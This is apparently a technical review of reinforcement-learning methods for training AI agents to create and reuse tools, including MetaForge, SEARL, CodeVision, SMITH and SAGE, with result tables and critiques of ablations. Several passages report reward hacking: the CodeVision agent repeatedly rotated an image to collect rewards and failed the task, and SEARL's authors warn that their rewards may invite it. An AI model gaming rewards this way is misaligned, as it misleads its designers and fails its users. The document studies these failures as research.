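The bonus again makes no difference, because the answer reward already gives the new tool the largest advantage possible in a group of eight. This happens because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. *GDPO* (2026) demonstrates this with two pairs of rollouts, one with rewards of 0 and 1 and the other with rewards of 0 and 2. GRPO gives both pairs the same advantages. Without the division, the advantages would be ±0.5 for the first pair and ±1 for the second. In the example above, the bonus would then raise the advantage from 0.88 to 1.31.

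MetaForge normalises only the total reward, whereas *GDPO* proposes normalising each reward separately before adding them up. The rollout with the new tool would then score +2.65 for its answer and another +2.65 for creating a tool, before a final rescaling across the batch.

The bonus acts mainly on tasks where the agent can succeed both with and without a new tool. It can't help if no rollout creates a working tool or if every answer is wrong, and it adds little if the agent succeeds only with a new tool. This limits what the bonus can teach, but it may still help by keeping the agent practising tool creation. An agent that occasionally creates tools on ordinary tasks is more likely to try creating one when a task requires it.

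Wei and colleagues argue that when existing tools are sufficient, creating another takes the trained agent time without improving its answer, and when they are not, the agent needs a new tool to succeed. The speed and answer rewards alone would produce both effects, so this explanation of the agent's choices barely involves the creation reward.

### What the trained agent did

With the training-time tools, MetaForge's agent requested a new tool 190 times in 24,005 test tasks, or about once in 126. It registered 123 tools, while 51 requests ended in errors and 16 produced duplicates. Before training, the agent made 34 requests and registered 5 tools. The share of successful requests therefore rose from 15% to 65%. The same large model wrote the code in both cases, so the trained agent probably asked for more suitable tools or described them better.

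The agent also became selective about when it created tools. It created almost none on the first six benchmarks, which cover document questions, counting and other kinds of task it had practised in training, but far more on WebSight and MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics problems with pictures. On WebSight, it called the tools it had created more than any other kind. With the second toolset, it requested only 12 tools and registered 11.

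Many of the created tools still caused errors when the agent used them. Wei and colleagues counted 515 crashes inside scripts run with the training-time tools, mostly from created tools on WebSight.

The agent averaged 88.14% accuracy over the 12 benchmarks, compared with 73.80% for the untrained model and 86.88% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method also raised the accuracy of two other starting models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 69.89% to 84.77% and InternVL3.5-14B, which comes from a different family, from 65.80% to 85.54%. These gains reflect the whole training method, including better use of ready-made tools.

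### What happens without the creation reward

To measure what each reward contributes, Wei and colleagues trained three more versions, each without one of the rewards:

| Training | Average, training-time tools | WebSight, training-time tools | Average, other tools | WebSight, other tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four rewards | 88.14% | 98.34% | 88.98% | 98.72% |
| No creation reward | 81.92% | 73.45% | 82.30% | 75.00% |
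| No speed reward | 84.69% | 90.80% | 84.51% | 90.65% |
| No format reward | 80.77% | 89.95% | 80.36% | 91.25% |
| Untrained model | 73.80% | 51.15% | 74.21% | 51.70% |

With the training-time tools, removing the creation reward lowered average accuracy by 6.2 points and WebSight accuracy by almost 25 points. Because WebSight is where the available tools most clearly fall short, the researchers conclude that the reward is important for creating tools on demand.

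But accuracy also fell on benchmarks where the agent creates almost no tools. It dropped from 77.98% to 68.88% on questions about maps, from 86.51% to 79.40% on reading book covers and from 80.52% to 74.25% on counting objects. WebSight accounts for only about a third of the fall in the overall average. The other 11 benchmarks fell by 4.5 points on average, and created tools can't explain most of that drop.

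With the second toolset, the fully trained agent registered only 11 tools in the whole test and hardly called any created tools, yet it scored nearly 24 points higher on WebSight (about 474 of 2,000 tasks) than the version trained without the creation reward. The reward must have changed something else about the agent, such as how well it wrote HTML itself or how it used the ready-made tools. The large WebSight gain with the first toolset may have the same cause.

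Removing a reward also changes the balance between the remaining ones. Without the creation reward, speed accounts for more of the differences in reward between correct rollouts, which could push the agent towards hasty answers. This is only one possible explanation, and accuracy was lower without the speed reward, so rewarding speed wasn't simply harmful.

Tuning may also account for part of the gap. Wei and colleagues tried 25 combinations of learning rate and format reward with the full method. Average accuracy on the same benchmarks ranged from 81.27% to 88.14%, and the main results use the best combination. The version without the creation reward scored 81.92%, which is within that range. If the researchers didn't tune that version separately, the comparison favours the full method.

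A cleaner test would be to switch off `create_skill` and the created tools in the fully trained agent. If WebSight accuracy then stayed near 98%, the tools would have contributed little. The ablation shows that training with the creation reward produced a better agent, but not that the agent was better because it created more tools.

### SEARL pays for any valid tool

*SEARL* (Feng, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a much smaller agent, Qwen3-4B, which writes its own tools. The agent starts with a Python interpreter and a Wikipedia search engine. It divides each question into subtasks and receives suggestions of suitable tools from its library. It can then call a tool, create a new function or answer.

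To create a function, the agent calls `create_and_execute_mcp` with a name, a description, the code and a first set of inputs. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to tools.) The system runs the function at once, which saves a turn and exposes code that crashes. The prompt gives an example that solves quadratic equations:

```python
def quadratic_solver(a, b, c):
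    import math
    d = b*b - 4*a*c
    if d > 0:
        r = math.sqrt(d)
        return [(-b + r)/(2*a), (-b - r)/(2*a)]
    if d == 0:
        r = -b/(2*a)
        return [r, r]
    return "complex roots"
```

The prompt instructs the agent to create a tool only if it is reusable. It also promises $1,000,000 for a correct solution, but this is not one of the training rewards.

The rewards include 1 for a correct answer and separate amounts for a usable plan, a new tool in the required format, a tool call that runs successfully and well-structured output. The agent earns the creation reward at the step where it creates the tool, even if its final answer is wrong. Feng and colleagues also penalize redundant tool calls and failed attempts to create a tool, heavily enough that the agent's total reward stayed mostly negative during training.

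SEARL can encourage tool creation in cases where MetaForge can't. Suppose all eight rollouts for a hard question give wrong answers and earn the same rewards, except that one also creates a valid tool. In MetaForge, the bonus would be 0 and the agent would learn nothing about creating tools from the group. In SEARL, the rollout with the new tool would have an advantage of +2.65 when the system compares whole rollouts.

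However, the tool may be useless. A smaller creation reward wouldn't solve this, because normalisation would scale it back up to +2.65. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyses a similar problem in agents that receive a small extra reward for predictions. GRPO cancels the coefficient meant to keep this reward small, and the agents' behaviour collapses during training.

SEARL has a partial safeguard, since it also compares individual steps. It collects all the steps that involve the same tool, across the rollouts for a task, and compares how much reward followed each one. If $A^E$ is the advantage of the whole rollout and $A^S$ is the advantage of a step within its tool's group, the step's final advantage is

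$$A = A^E + \omega A^S$$

where $\omega$ sets the weight of the comparison between steps. If several rollouts call the same tool, and one does so with better inputs and then succeeds, training can strengthen that particular call, which ordinary GRPO can't do. But a tool that appears in only one step has nothing to be compared with, which is a likely situation for a brand-new tool.

For each question, the system saves only the tools from the rollout with the highest total reward, and it merges tools whose descriptions are very similar. This filter removes many tools, but the agent still earns its reward for making them.

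Feng and colleagues trained the agent on 10,000 questions and compared it with the same model trained with GRPO:

| Test | GRPO | SEARL |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 88.7% | 86.2% |
| MATH500, harder mathematics | 73.6% | 68.2% |
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| HotpotQA, multi-step questions | 21.5% | 33.5% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, multi-step questions | 34.5% | 36.0% |
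| MuSiQue, multi-step questions | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Bamboogle, multi-step questions | 16.0% | 30.4% |

SEARL did worse on GSM8K and on MATH500, where it solved 27 fewer of the 500 problems. The researchers suggest that creating tools gets in the way when a problem is simple enough to solve directly. On AIME, SEARL solved 10 of the 30 problems and GRPO solved 4, but ARPO, another reinforcement-learning method, also solved 10. Another method, DAPO, matched SEARL on HotpotQA and came within a point of it on 2WikiMultihopQA. SEARL had a clear lead over all the alternatives only on Bamboogle.

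SEARL differs from these methods in its planning, library and comparison of steps, as well as in its creation reward. In the ablation, removing the comparison of steps lowered results the most. Removing the step rewards also lowered results, but this removed the rewards for planning and successful calls along with the one for creating tools, so the effect of the creation reward alone is unknown.

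Feng and colleagues acknowledge that many of the tools are trivial and too simple for other language models to reuse, which they attribute to the model's small size. They also acknowledge that the rewards may encourage reward hacking, in which the agent collects rewards without doing what the designers wanted. Rewarding any tool in a valid format makes both problems more likely, since even a function that adds two numbers earns the reward.

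An agent can also be trained to build a library without rewarding each addition. *Skill1* (2026) derives every training signal, including the one for adding new skills, from whether the agent completes its tasks. Its skills are strategies written in ordinary language, which the agent follows as advice. These strategies can be vague or wrong but can't crash as code can, so the method may not transfer easily to functions.

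### Bonuses for calling tools

There is more evidence on bonuses for calling ready-made tools. These bonuses have a similar form and are easier to test. Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, started with Mini-o3, an agent that can zoom into parts of a picture. They trained it on 1,200 questions about the positions of objects in three-dimensional space, such as which of two objects a person is facing. Zooming helps with some of these questions but is unnecessary for others.

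In one version, the agent received a bonus for zooming at least once, but only if it also answered correctly. The bonus comes from DeepEyes, an earlier agent of the same kind. Another version replaced the bonus with entropy regularisation, a term in the training objective that keeps the model's choices of words from becoming too predictable. The main test, 3DSRBench, has 5,250 questions, and CV-Bench-3D tests simpler judgements of depth:

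| Training | Rollouts that zoom, start to end | 3DSRBench | CV-Bench-3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Mini-o3) | | 54.5% | 77.6% |
| Outcome reward | about 20% to 2% | 59.2% | 76.7% |
| Outcome reward, zoom banned | 0% | 58.1% | |
| Bonus for zooming | about 20% to 100% | 59.9% | 74.5% |
| Entropy regularisation | about 20% to 3% | 62.9% | 78.8% |
| Entropy regularisation, zoom banned | 0% | 57.8% | |

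The bonus was very effective at making the agent zoom, but accuracy was only 0.7 points higher than with the outcome reward. Even that gain may not be real, because a model matched the agent's answers to the multiple-choice options and sometimes made mistakes. People who checked samples disagreed with the model on 2.3% of answers with the outcome reward and 6.25% with the bonus. On CV-Bench-3D, the agent trained with the bonus did worse than before training.

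GRPO's normalisation helps to explain why the agent ended up zooming every time. If all eight rollouts are correct and only one zooms, that one gets an advantage of +2.65, however small the bonus is. The agent therefore learns to zoom even from easy questions, where an outcome reward alone would teach it nothing. MetaForge's creation reward has the same form, but its speed reward counteracts it. Its agent also took the rewarded action much less often at the start. Either difference could explain why tool creation stayed rare in MetaForge.

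Kim and colleagues found that the agent with the bonus zoomed about three times as often as the one with the outcome reward, but kept returning to similar parts of the picture. Two of its zooms for the same question had an average overlap of 0.557, where 1 means identical areas, compared with 0.554 for the agent with the outcome reward. Entropy regularisation reduced the overlap to 0.494. In one picture, the ordinary agent concentrated on a man's upper body, while the agent with entropy regularisation also examined the pushchair that the question was about.

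They conclude that tools can serve as scaffolding, because zooming early in training exposes the agent to more of each picture and the benefit remains after the agent stops zooming. Entropy regularisation raised accuracy when the agent could zoom but not when zooming was banned, which supports this conclusion. Applying the regularisation for only the first 60 of 100 training steps still gave 62.5% accuracy.

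The pattern held in two further tests. One used a "curiosity" bonus that Su and colleagues had designed for Pixel Reasoner, which is larger when the agent rarely uses its tools. This bonus also raised zooming to nearly 100% and had little effect on accuracy. On questions about medical images, an agent with several tools, including OCR and object detection, scored 46.3% with the outcome reward, 47.2% with a bonus for using tools and 48.8% with entropy regularisation.

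None of these agents could create tools. But if a bonus for zooming mostly produces more zooms into the same places, a bonus for creating tools may mostly produce more tools of the same kind. The number of tools an agent creates is therefore a poor measure of whether its training worked.

### Paying only for tools that help

A more selective bonus would reward a tool only if it improved the agent's chances of success. Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Thinking with Programming Vision* with CodeVision, an agent that writes Python code to process images. CodeVision can call any image operation it can program, but it doesn't save its code as tools for later tasks.

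CodeVision's training questions often come with pictures that someone has rotated, mirrored or left too large to read without cropping. The researchers label the operations that each question requires and reward the agent for using them. Other operations, such as increasing the contrast, are optional. To find out whether these help, the system divides the eight rollouts for a question into those that used an optional operation and those that didn't. It then calculates

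$$r_{\text{nec}} = \max\left(0,\; \text{accuracy with the operation} - \text{accuracy without it}\right)$$

The system adds this bonus to every correct rollout that used the optional operation, but only if at most one rollout succeeded without it. Suppose the operation is increasing the contrast. Five of eight rollouts use it and four of those are correct, and one of the other three is correct. The bonus is the difference between the two success rates, $4/5 - 1/3 \approx 0.47$, which the researchers multiply by 0.2.

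This bonus has the same limit as MetaForge's. If no rollout succeeds without the operation, every correct rollout gets the bonus, so normalisation removes its effect unless the other rewards differ. In the example above, one rollout did succeed without the operation, so the bonus has a modest effect. Counting only the answer and this bonus, the correct rollouts that used the operation have an advantage of +0.81, and the one that didn't has +0.63.

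Comparing only eight rollouts is also noisy. If a single rollout uses an operation and happens to be right while the other seven are wrong, the bonus reaches its maximum of 1. The same would happen with a new tool that only one rollout created. Guo and colleagues also give a further bonus to any correct rollout that uses an optional operation, whether or not the operation helped, which makes the scheme less selective than the formula alone would make it.

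During training, the agent increasingly solved questions by adjusting brightness, sharpening pictures and converting them to greyscale, although the reinforcement-learning data didn't call for these operations. But it first needed about 5,000 demonstrations of tool use. Without them, reinforcement learning produced no meaningful improvement, which the researchers attribute to the enormous number of programs the agent could write.

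The rewards also led to reward hacking. In one example, a picture only needed to be rotated by 90 degrees. The agent rotated it correctly, then kept applying other rotations to collect more rewards, ruined the picture and failed the task. Guo and colleagues therefore added penalties for taking too many turns, for rotating a picture that was already upright and for getting the right answer after cropping the wrong area.

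They tested the penalties by training one version without them and another without any of the rewards for using operations. MVToolBench, the researchers' own benchmark, asks about tiny text in rotated or mirrored pictures, while V\* asks about small details in ordinary ones:

| Version | MVToolBench | V\* |
|---|---|---|
| Full CodeVision | 60.1% | 83.7% |
| No rewards for using operations | 50.7% | 78.5% |
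| No penalties | 55.9% | 71.2% |
| Original model | 18.1% | 74.6% |

On MVToolBench, where every picture needs several operations, rewarding them helped even without the penalties. On V\*, where cropping is often enough, the version with rewards but no penalties did worse than both the version without those rewards and the original model.

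## Training one model both to write and to use tools

Unlike MetaForge, Tam and colleagues' SMITH system trains a single small model both to write tools and to use them. Its reward for a tool depends on how many new questions the tool helps answer, whereas SEARL rewards any tool in a valid format. The slightly older SAGE system gives a bonus when a tool from one task helps the agent complete the next.

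### Building and using in separate rollouts

Half of the prompts in each SMITH training batch are build tasks. The model receives four solved examples of one kind of problem, such as writing numbers in other bases, and has to work out a general method. It then writes a Python function and a matching schema.

To score the tool, an evaluator model tries to use it to answer 16 further questions that the model that wrote the tool never sees. The evaluator sees the schema but not the code, so it can call the tool correctly only if the schema is clear. The evaluator starts as a copy of the untrained model, and SMITH replaces it with a copy of the model in training every five updates.

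The 16 hidden questions are harder than the four examples. For the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the examples have three disks and the hidden questions have five. A function that always returned the seven moves for three disks would fit every example and fail every hidden question.

The other half of each batch consists of use tasks. The model receives one question and the schemas of three tools, only one of which suits the question. It has five turns to call the right tool and answer. The tools come from a shared pool that holds up to 20 for each kind of problem. A tool enters the pool if it helped with at least one of its 16 questions, and the lowest-scoring tool leaves when the pool is full. A use task draws the newest suitable tool instead of the best one, so the model sometimes practises with poor tools.

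Both kinds of rollout update the same weights, using a variant of GRPO called DAPO.

### What each reward measures

The evaluation reward is the share of hidden questions that the evaluator answers correctly with the tool:

$$r_{\text{eval}} = \frac{\text{correct answers obtained through the tool}}{16}$$

This detects code that is wrong or too narrow, as well as schemas that lead the evaluator to make bad calls.

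The format reward is 0.5 if the response contains exactly one block of Python and exactly one schema, and their function names and parameters match; otherwise it is 0. If the code or the schema is missing, the rollout ends with no reward.

For the judge reward, another language model reads the code and the schema and gives an overall score, $s$, between 0 and 1:

$$r_{\text{judge}} = \begin{cases} -0.5 & \text{if the code has a syntax error} \\ 0.5\,s & \text{if code and schema disagree} \\ s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

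The judge can detect faults that the 16 questions don't expose. SMITH adds the format and evaluation rewards but passes the judge reward to the training algorithm separately, with its own weight. It is unclear which model is the judge. Some parts of the paper describe it as a regularly updated copy of the model in training, and others as a separate 30-billion-parameter model.

In use tasks, the only reward is for correctness. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\rho$ is the share of the five turns that the model used, then

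$$r_{\text{correct}} = 2c\,\eta(\rho), \qquad \eta(\rho) = \begin{cases} 1 - 0.6\rho & \rho \le 0.5 \\ \max\left(0.3,\; 0.7\,(2 - 2\rho)^2\right) & \rho > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

A correct answer earns a reward of 1.52 after two turns and 0.6 after four or five. This reward trains the model to choose the right tool and call it without wasting turns.

In both kinds of task, a correct answer gets no reward if the model reached it without a successful tool call. Qwen3-4B, the main model in the experiments, can solve 58.0% of the hardest questions in the training families by reasoning in text. If such answers counted, a useless tool could get an evaluation reward of more than half, because the evaluator would ignore the tool and work out the answers itself. Good and useless tools would then score much closer together, and the model would have less to learn from.

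### Scoring a tool for base conversion

Base conversion is one of the training families. The four examples use bases 2 to 10 and numbers up to 500, while the hidden questions use bases up to 16 and numbers from 2,000 to 5,000. Suppose the model writes this function:

```python
def convert_to_base(number: int, base: int) -> str:
    """Write a positive whole number in another base."""
    digits = ""
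    while number > 0:
        digits = str(number % base) + digits
        number //= base
    return digits
```

The function correctly converts 45 to 101101 in base 2. But in bases above 10, it writes the digits from ten upwards as ordinary numbers instead of letters. For 3054 in base 16, it returns 111414 instead of `bee`. The model could fix this by replacing `str(number % base)` with `"0123456789abcdef"[number % base]`.

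The next table applies SMITH's rules to several versions of the tool. The judge's scores and the numbers of correct answers are invented:

| Version | Format | Evaluation | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected function, clear schema | 0.5 | 16/16 = 1 | 0.8 |
| Function as above, clear schema | 0.5 | 12/16 = 0.75 | 0.4 |
| Corrected function, parameters called `a` and `b` with no description | 0.5 | 8/16 = 0.5 | 0.4 |
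| Corrected function, but the schema has `radix` instead of `base` | 0 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 |
| Missing colon in the code | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the third version, the code is correct, but it is unclear which parameter is the number and which is the base, so the evaluator sometimes swaps them. Testing the code alone would miss this. In the fourth version, every call crashes because the function has no parameter named `radix`.

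Even the corrected function wrongly returns an empty string for 0. The hidden questions can't expose this error because their numbers start at 2,000, but a judge that reads the code might notice it.

(One appendix states that every function must be called `solve` and take the whole question as text. The judge's instructions instead favour descriptive names and separate parameters, as in this example.)

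### A failure during training

An earlier version of SMITH broke down after five updates. The share of build rollouts that failed the basic check on code and schema had fallen from 34.9% to 2.6%, but it rose to 23.9% at the next update and 28.6% at the one after. The average evaluation reward halved, from 0.66 to 0.33.

The model had started to split its code into several helper functions, and the schema often named a function that didn't exist, such as `find_lcm` in one case.

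Tam and colleagues blame the problem on a conflict between two rewards. The basic check gave no reward to a tool with a missing function, while the judge only halved the tool's score. The judge also praised code with neat helper functions. Tam and colleagues changed the judge's score for a missing function to 0 and added this rule to its instructions, with an example of the mistake.

Part of this explanation is doubtful. The paper also reports that rollouts which failed the basic check ended before the judge evaluated them, so the judge's partial credit can't have rewarded those tools directly. More plausibly, the judge rewarded helper functions in tools that still worked, and the model then overused them. The failure couldn't be predicted from the average rewards, which were rising until it began, so the researchers recommend tracking each kind of error separately.

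### Results on new kinds of problem

SMITH's training problems come from the collection in *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025), which has more than 100 programs that generate questions at a chosen difficulty and check the answers exactly. Tam and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 13 families of problems, including greatest common divisors, polynomial equations and Caesar ciphers. They held out 10 others for testing, including calendar arithmetic, anagrams and syllogisms. Each training run used only 60 updates and took 36 to 72 hours on one graphics processor.

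In the test, the model writes a tool for each family from a few examples and applies it to all of that family's questions. The comparison includes LATM, CRAFT and TroVE, and also KTCE, which revises a tool library over several rounds before the test. Unless the table gives another size, every method uses Qwen3-4B:

| Method | 13 training families | 10 held-out families | Output tokens per question |
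|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in text, no tools | 58.0% | 55.7% | 3,206 |
| LATM, prompted | 77.6% | 58.3% | 174 |
| LATM, prompted, 30B model | 74.0% | 74.1% | 405 |
| CRAFT, prompted | 74.1% | 76.5% | 418 |
| TroVE, prompted | 52.6% | 55.9% | 575 |
| KTCE, prompted | 61.0% | 65.1% | 404 |
| ReTool, trained on a 32B model's code | 92.2% | 63.2% | 633 |
| LATM, trained on GPT-4.1's tools | 81.7% | 65.8% | 207 |
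| SMITH | 85.2% | 79.9% | 100 |

On the held-out families, SMITH scored 21.6 points higher than the same model prompted to write tools, and 5.8 points higher than a prompted model with 30 billion parameters. It also wrote by far the shortest answers, because the function did most of the computation.

The 21.6-point gap may exaggerate the effect of training. The held-out score is an average of five group scores, and more than half of the gap comes from algebra, where SMITH scored 97.9% and the prompted model 38.6%. That group has only two families, so one or two faulty functions could account for much of the difference. An appendix states that a model gets no second attempt if its tool fails to run, and that every question then scores zero. (The main text instead describes writing several versions and keeping the best.)

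CRAFT, a stronger baseline, used the same 4B model without any training and scored 3.4 points below SMITH, whose score had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across repeated tests. CRAFT was ahead in games, arithmetic and algorithms, but it generated about four times as many tokens per question as SMITH. SMITH's overall lead came mainly from logic, where it scored 74.2% and CRAFT scored 27.4%.

ReTool's fall from 92.2% to 63.2% is harder to interpret. Tam and colleagues argue that ReTool had overfitted to its training problems. But they trained it on a public dataset of code examples, not on SMITH's 13 families, so both groups of families should have been fairly new to it. ReTool's approach may instead suit the 13 families better.

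The experiment also lacks a control model trained to answer questions from the same 13 families directly, without tools. Stojanovski and colleagues found that such training can help with quite different problems. Training their 3-billion-parameter model on algorithmic tasks raised its algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9%. Some of SMITH's improvement on held-out families could therefore come from a better general grasp of such problems. SMITH's answers are too short to contain much written reasoning, but a better grasp could still improve the functions it writes.

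### Tables and images

Tam and colleagues also tested SMITH on two kinds of task it had not been trained on. TabMWP, a dataset of word problems about tables, had become too easy, since Qwen3-4B could answer 96.8% of the questions by reasoning in text. They made a harder version by adding rows, sometimes thousands, along with irrelevant columns and confusingly similar names. For example, one original question compares what Eve and Eli gave to charity, and its new table has 308 rows, including entries for "Ev" and "Elliot".

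For images, the researchers used GQA, a set of questions about photographs. Qwen3-4B can't process pictures, so its tool had to combine three ready-made functions that locate objects, crop a region and answer a question about an image. The model wrote ten versions of the tool, and the researchers kept the one that did best on 100 validation questions.

| Method | Harder TabMWP | GQA |
|---|---|---|
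| LATM, prompted | 19.7% | 35.0% |
| LATM, prompted, 30B model | 0.7% | 29.8% |
| CRAFT, prompted | 30.0% | 21.9% |
| TroVE, prompted | 36.4% | 21.4% |
| LATM, trained on GPT-4.1's tools | 7.1% | 56.0% |
| SMITH | 40.4% | 42.6% |

SMITH had the best score on tables, but on images it scored well below the model trained on GPT-4.1's tools. The researchers say this is because GPT-4.1's examples showed that model how to use visual functions. However, they mention only the 13 text-based families when describing the training data, so the cause isn't clear.

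Each score on these benchmarks depends on a single function, so large differences are less impressive than they look. The 30B model probably scored 0.7% on tables because it wrote one bad tool, rather than because it was incapable of writing a good one. On GQA, the function relies heavily on a ready-made model that answers questions about images, and a function that only passed every question to that model would get some right.

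The training also helped the models use tools that people had written. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models correctly call the functions they are given, Qwen3-4B rose from 45.1% to 48.6%. With the same training, Qwen3-8B, a model twice the size, rose from 43.3% to 55.8%.

### What each part of the training contributes

To find out which parts of SMITH matter, Tam and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in several reduced versions:

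| Version | Training families | Held-out families | Harder TabMWP | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61.9% | 47.0% | 19.7% | 20.9% |
| Rewarded only for writing tools, 30B evaluator | 77.4% | 59.4% | 15.6% | 37.0% |
| Rewarded only for writing tools, 4B evaluator | 73.9% | 68.8% | 17.7% | 35.8% |
| Separate models for writing and using | 76.4% | 58.9% | 13.9% | 35.0% |
| SMITH, evaluator never updated | 80.3% | 66.9% | 25.8% | 24.6% |
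| SMITH, no judge | 82.6% | 67.8% | 18.3% | 42.6% |
| SMITH, one hidden question instead of 16 | 78.6% | 73.9% | 46.8% | 32.3% |
| Full SMITH | 86.6% | 78.3% | 40.4% | 42.6% |

Rewarding only the writing of tools raised the held-out score from 47.0% to 59.4% when a 30B model tested the tools, and to 68.8% when a 4B model did. The smaller tester probably worked better because a strong model can use an awkward schema that a small model can't. This suggests that a tool's reward should come from tests with the kind of model that will use it.

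The researchers conclude that training one model for both jobs caused the improvement, because separate models scored only 58.9%. But the two-model setup used the tool writer trained with the 30B evaluator, and that writer already scored 59.4% by itself. Adding a specialist in using tools did not improve that writer's score. A fair test would pair the specialist with the better writer, which scored 68.8%.

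Training one model for both jobs wasn't enough without the rest of the method either. Without the judge, or without updates to the evaluator, the model scored slightly lower on held-out families than the better of the versions that only wrote tools, and about 10 points lower than the full method. Using one hidden question instead of 16 lowered the score on held-out families by 4.4 points, although it gave the best result on tables.

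These results come from single training runs, so small differences mean little. The paper also reports inconsistent scores. The full method's held-out score differs only slightly, at 79.8% in the abstract, 79.9% in the main results and 78.3% in the ablation. But the untrained model scores 58.3% in the main results and 47.0% in the ablation, so the gain from training is either 22 or 31 points. The main results use a rewritten LATM prompt, which may explain some of the difference.

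### Tools for a smaller and a larger model

Tam and colleagues also tested whether SMITH's tools help a model that didn't write them. They gave the tools to LFM2.5-350M, which has less than a tenth as many parameters as the model that wrote them. On held-out families, LFM2.5-350M scored 11.6% without tools, 23.4% with tools from the untrained 4B model, 41.5% with tools from the 30B model and 42.9% with SMITH's tools.

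On the training families, the gain from SMITH's training was much smaller. According to the paper's table, the 350M model scored 36.8% with the untrained 4B model's tools and 38.9% with SMITH's, though the text gives 21.1% for SMITH's. The tools barely helped on the two other benchmarks, where the small model scored 4.2% on tables and 0.1% on images, because it couldn't call them properly.

They also gave SMITH's tools to the 30B model and compared the results with those it got from its own:

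| Tools the 30B model used | Held-out families | Training families | Harder TabMWP | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 71.9% | 78.1% | 0.7% | 20.2% |
| SMITH's | 74.5% | 84.6% | 38.8% | 30.2% |

The larger model did better with the smaller model's tools on all four tests, though it gained only 2.6 points on held-out families. But it did no better with them than SMITH's 4B model did, and on images it scored 30.2%, compared with 42.6% for the 4B model. Practice at using tools probably helped the 4B model make up for its size.

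### One tool at a time, and only on request

During training, the model never wrote several tools at once or called several in the same turn. Tam and colleagues suspect that the untrained model already tended to use one tool at a time and that their reward didn't encourage anything else. The format reward actually discouraged writing several tools, because a response with two functions in separate blocks lost the 0.5 for format. The prompt also allowed only one block of Python and one schema. The model may be capable of writing sets of tools that work together, but this training didn't reward it for doing so.

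The model in SMITH also doesn't learn when to create a tool. A build task requires it to write one, and a use task supplies one unless the pool is empty, in which case the model writes one first. The model never has to decide whether an existing tool is good enough or whether it could answer without one.

The problems are also unusually suitable for tools because they are short and have exact answers, and one function can usually solve a whole family of them. Tam and colleagues trained no model larger than 8 billion parameters, and the method may add less to models that already write good tools. Qwen3-8B improved from 72.2% to 81.7% on held-out problem families, a smaller gain than Qwen3-4B's. Granite-3.3, a weaker 8B model from another model family, gained 6.5 points but reached only 28.5%, so a low starting score doesn't guarantee a large gain.

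### SAGE rewards a tool for helping with the next task

In *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to longer tasks. They used their method, SAGE, to train an agent on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps such as Gmail, Spotify and the payment service Venmo. Together, the apps have 457 functions. AppWorld has 750 tasks, grouped into 250 scenarios of three similar tasks each.

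In one scenario, the agent must text those of the user's parents and siblings who don't have a Venmo account. The next task asks for a similar message to siblings and roommates. During the first task, the trained agent wrote five functions that log in to the phone app, find contacts by relationship, log in to Venmo, check who has an account and send the messages. It completed the next task by calling these functions in order.

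As in DynaSaur, the agent writes a function and calls it at once, and the system saves it if it runs without error. During training, each rollout covers two tasks from the same scenario. The library starts empty, and functions from the first task are available in the second. If $r^1$ and $r^2$ are the shares of each task that the agent completed, and $u$ is 1 if it used a function from the first task in the second, the rewards are

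$$R^1 = r^1 + \mathbf{1}[r^1 = 1]\cdot\mathbf{1}[r^2 = 1]\cdot u$$

$$R^2 = r^2 + \mathbf{1}[r^2 = 1]\cdot u$$

The bonus in $R^1$ rewards a tool's later benefits, which an ordinary outcome reward arrives too early to include. If all eight rollouts complete both tasks but only one reuses a function, outcome rewards alone would make every advantage for the first task zero. With the bonus, the rollout that wrote the reused function earns 2 and the others earn 1. Wang and colleagues subtract the group's mean but don't divide by its standard deviation, so the advantages are +0.875 and −0.125.

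An agent that uses the function in the second task gets the bonus, which doubles its reward, even if it could easily have completed the task without the function. *Skill1* has a stricter rule, under which the reward for a new written strategy depends on whether it improves on what the library already offers.

### What SAGE's library adds

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B, first on 1,129 examples from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then with SAGE. The standard test set has 168 tasks in 56 scenarios. The results are averages of three test runs:

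| Agent | Tasks completed | Scenarios with all three tasks completed | Steps per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, prompted to build a library | 30.7% | 19.6% | 13.4 | 2,988 |
| Trained on Claude's examples only | 55.2% | 41.7% | 11.4 | 1,340 |
| GRPO, no library | 69.2% | 51.8% | 16.4 | 3,613 |
| Claude's examples, then GRPO, no library | 66.1% | 51.2% | 12.8 | 1,284 |
| SAGE | 72.0% | 60.7% | 12.1 | 1,475 |
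| SAGE, library emptied for each test task | 71.4% | 54.8% | 16.0 | 1,937 |

SAGE completed 60.7% of scenarios, which is 8.9 percentage points, or five scenarios, more than GRPO without a library. On a harder test set that includes apps not used in training, SAGE completed 50.1% of tasks and GRPO completed 40.7%.

The last row shows the effect of the library alone, because it uses the same trained agent without its saved functions. In this experiment, the library mostly made the agent faster and more consistent. It reduced the steps per task by a quarter and raised the number of fully completed scenarios by about three, but made almost no difference to the number of individual tasks completed.

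The abstract also reports that SAGE used 59% fewer tokens than GRPO, but most of this reduction did not come from reusing functions. Even with an empty library, SAGE's agent used 46% fewer tokens. The agent trained on Claude's examples and then with ordinary GRPO had no library at all, yet it used fewer tokens than SAGE. It had probably picked up a more concise style from the examples.

Those examples were still important to SAGE's success. When Wang and colleagues started reinforcement learning from the untrained model, it completed only 40.7% of tasks and 25.6% of scenarios. Training first on the model's own successful examples raised these figures to 66.5% and 53.6%. This fits the argument that reinforcement learning needs some competent tool creation to build on. When prompted to write functions, the untrained model wrote more of them than SAGE's trained agent did, but used fewer.

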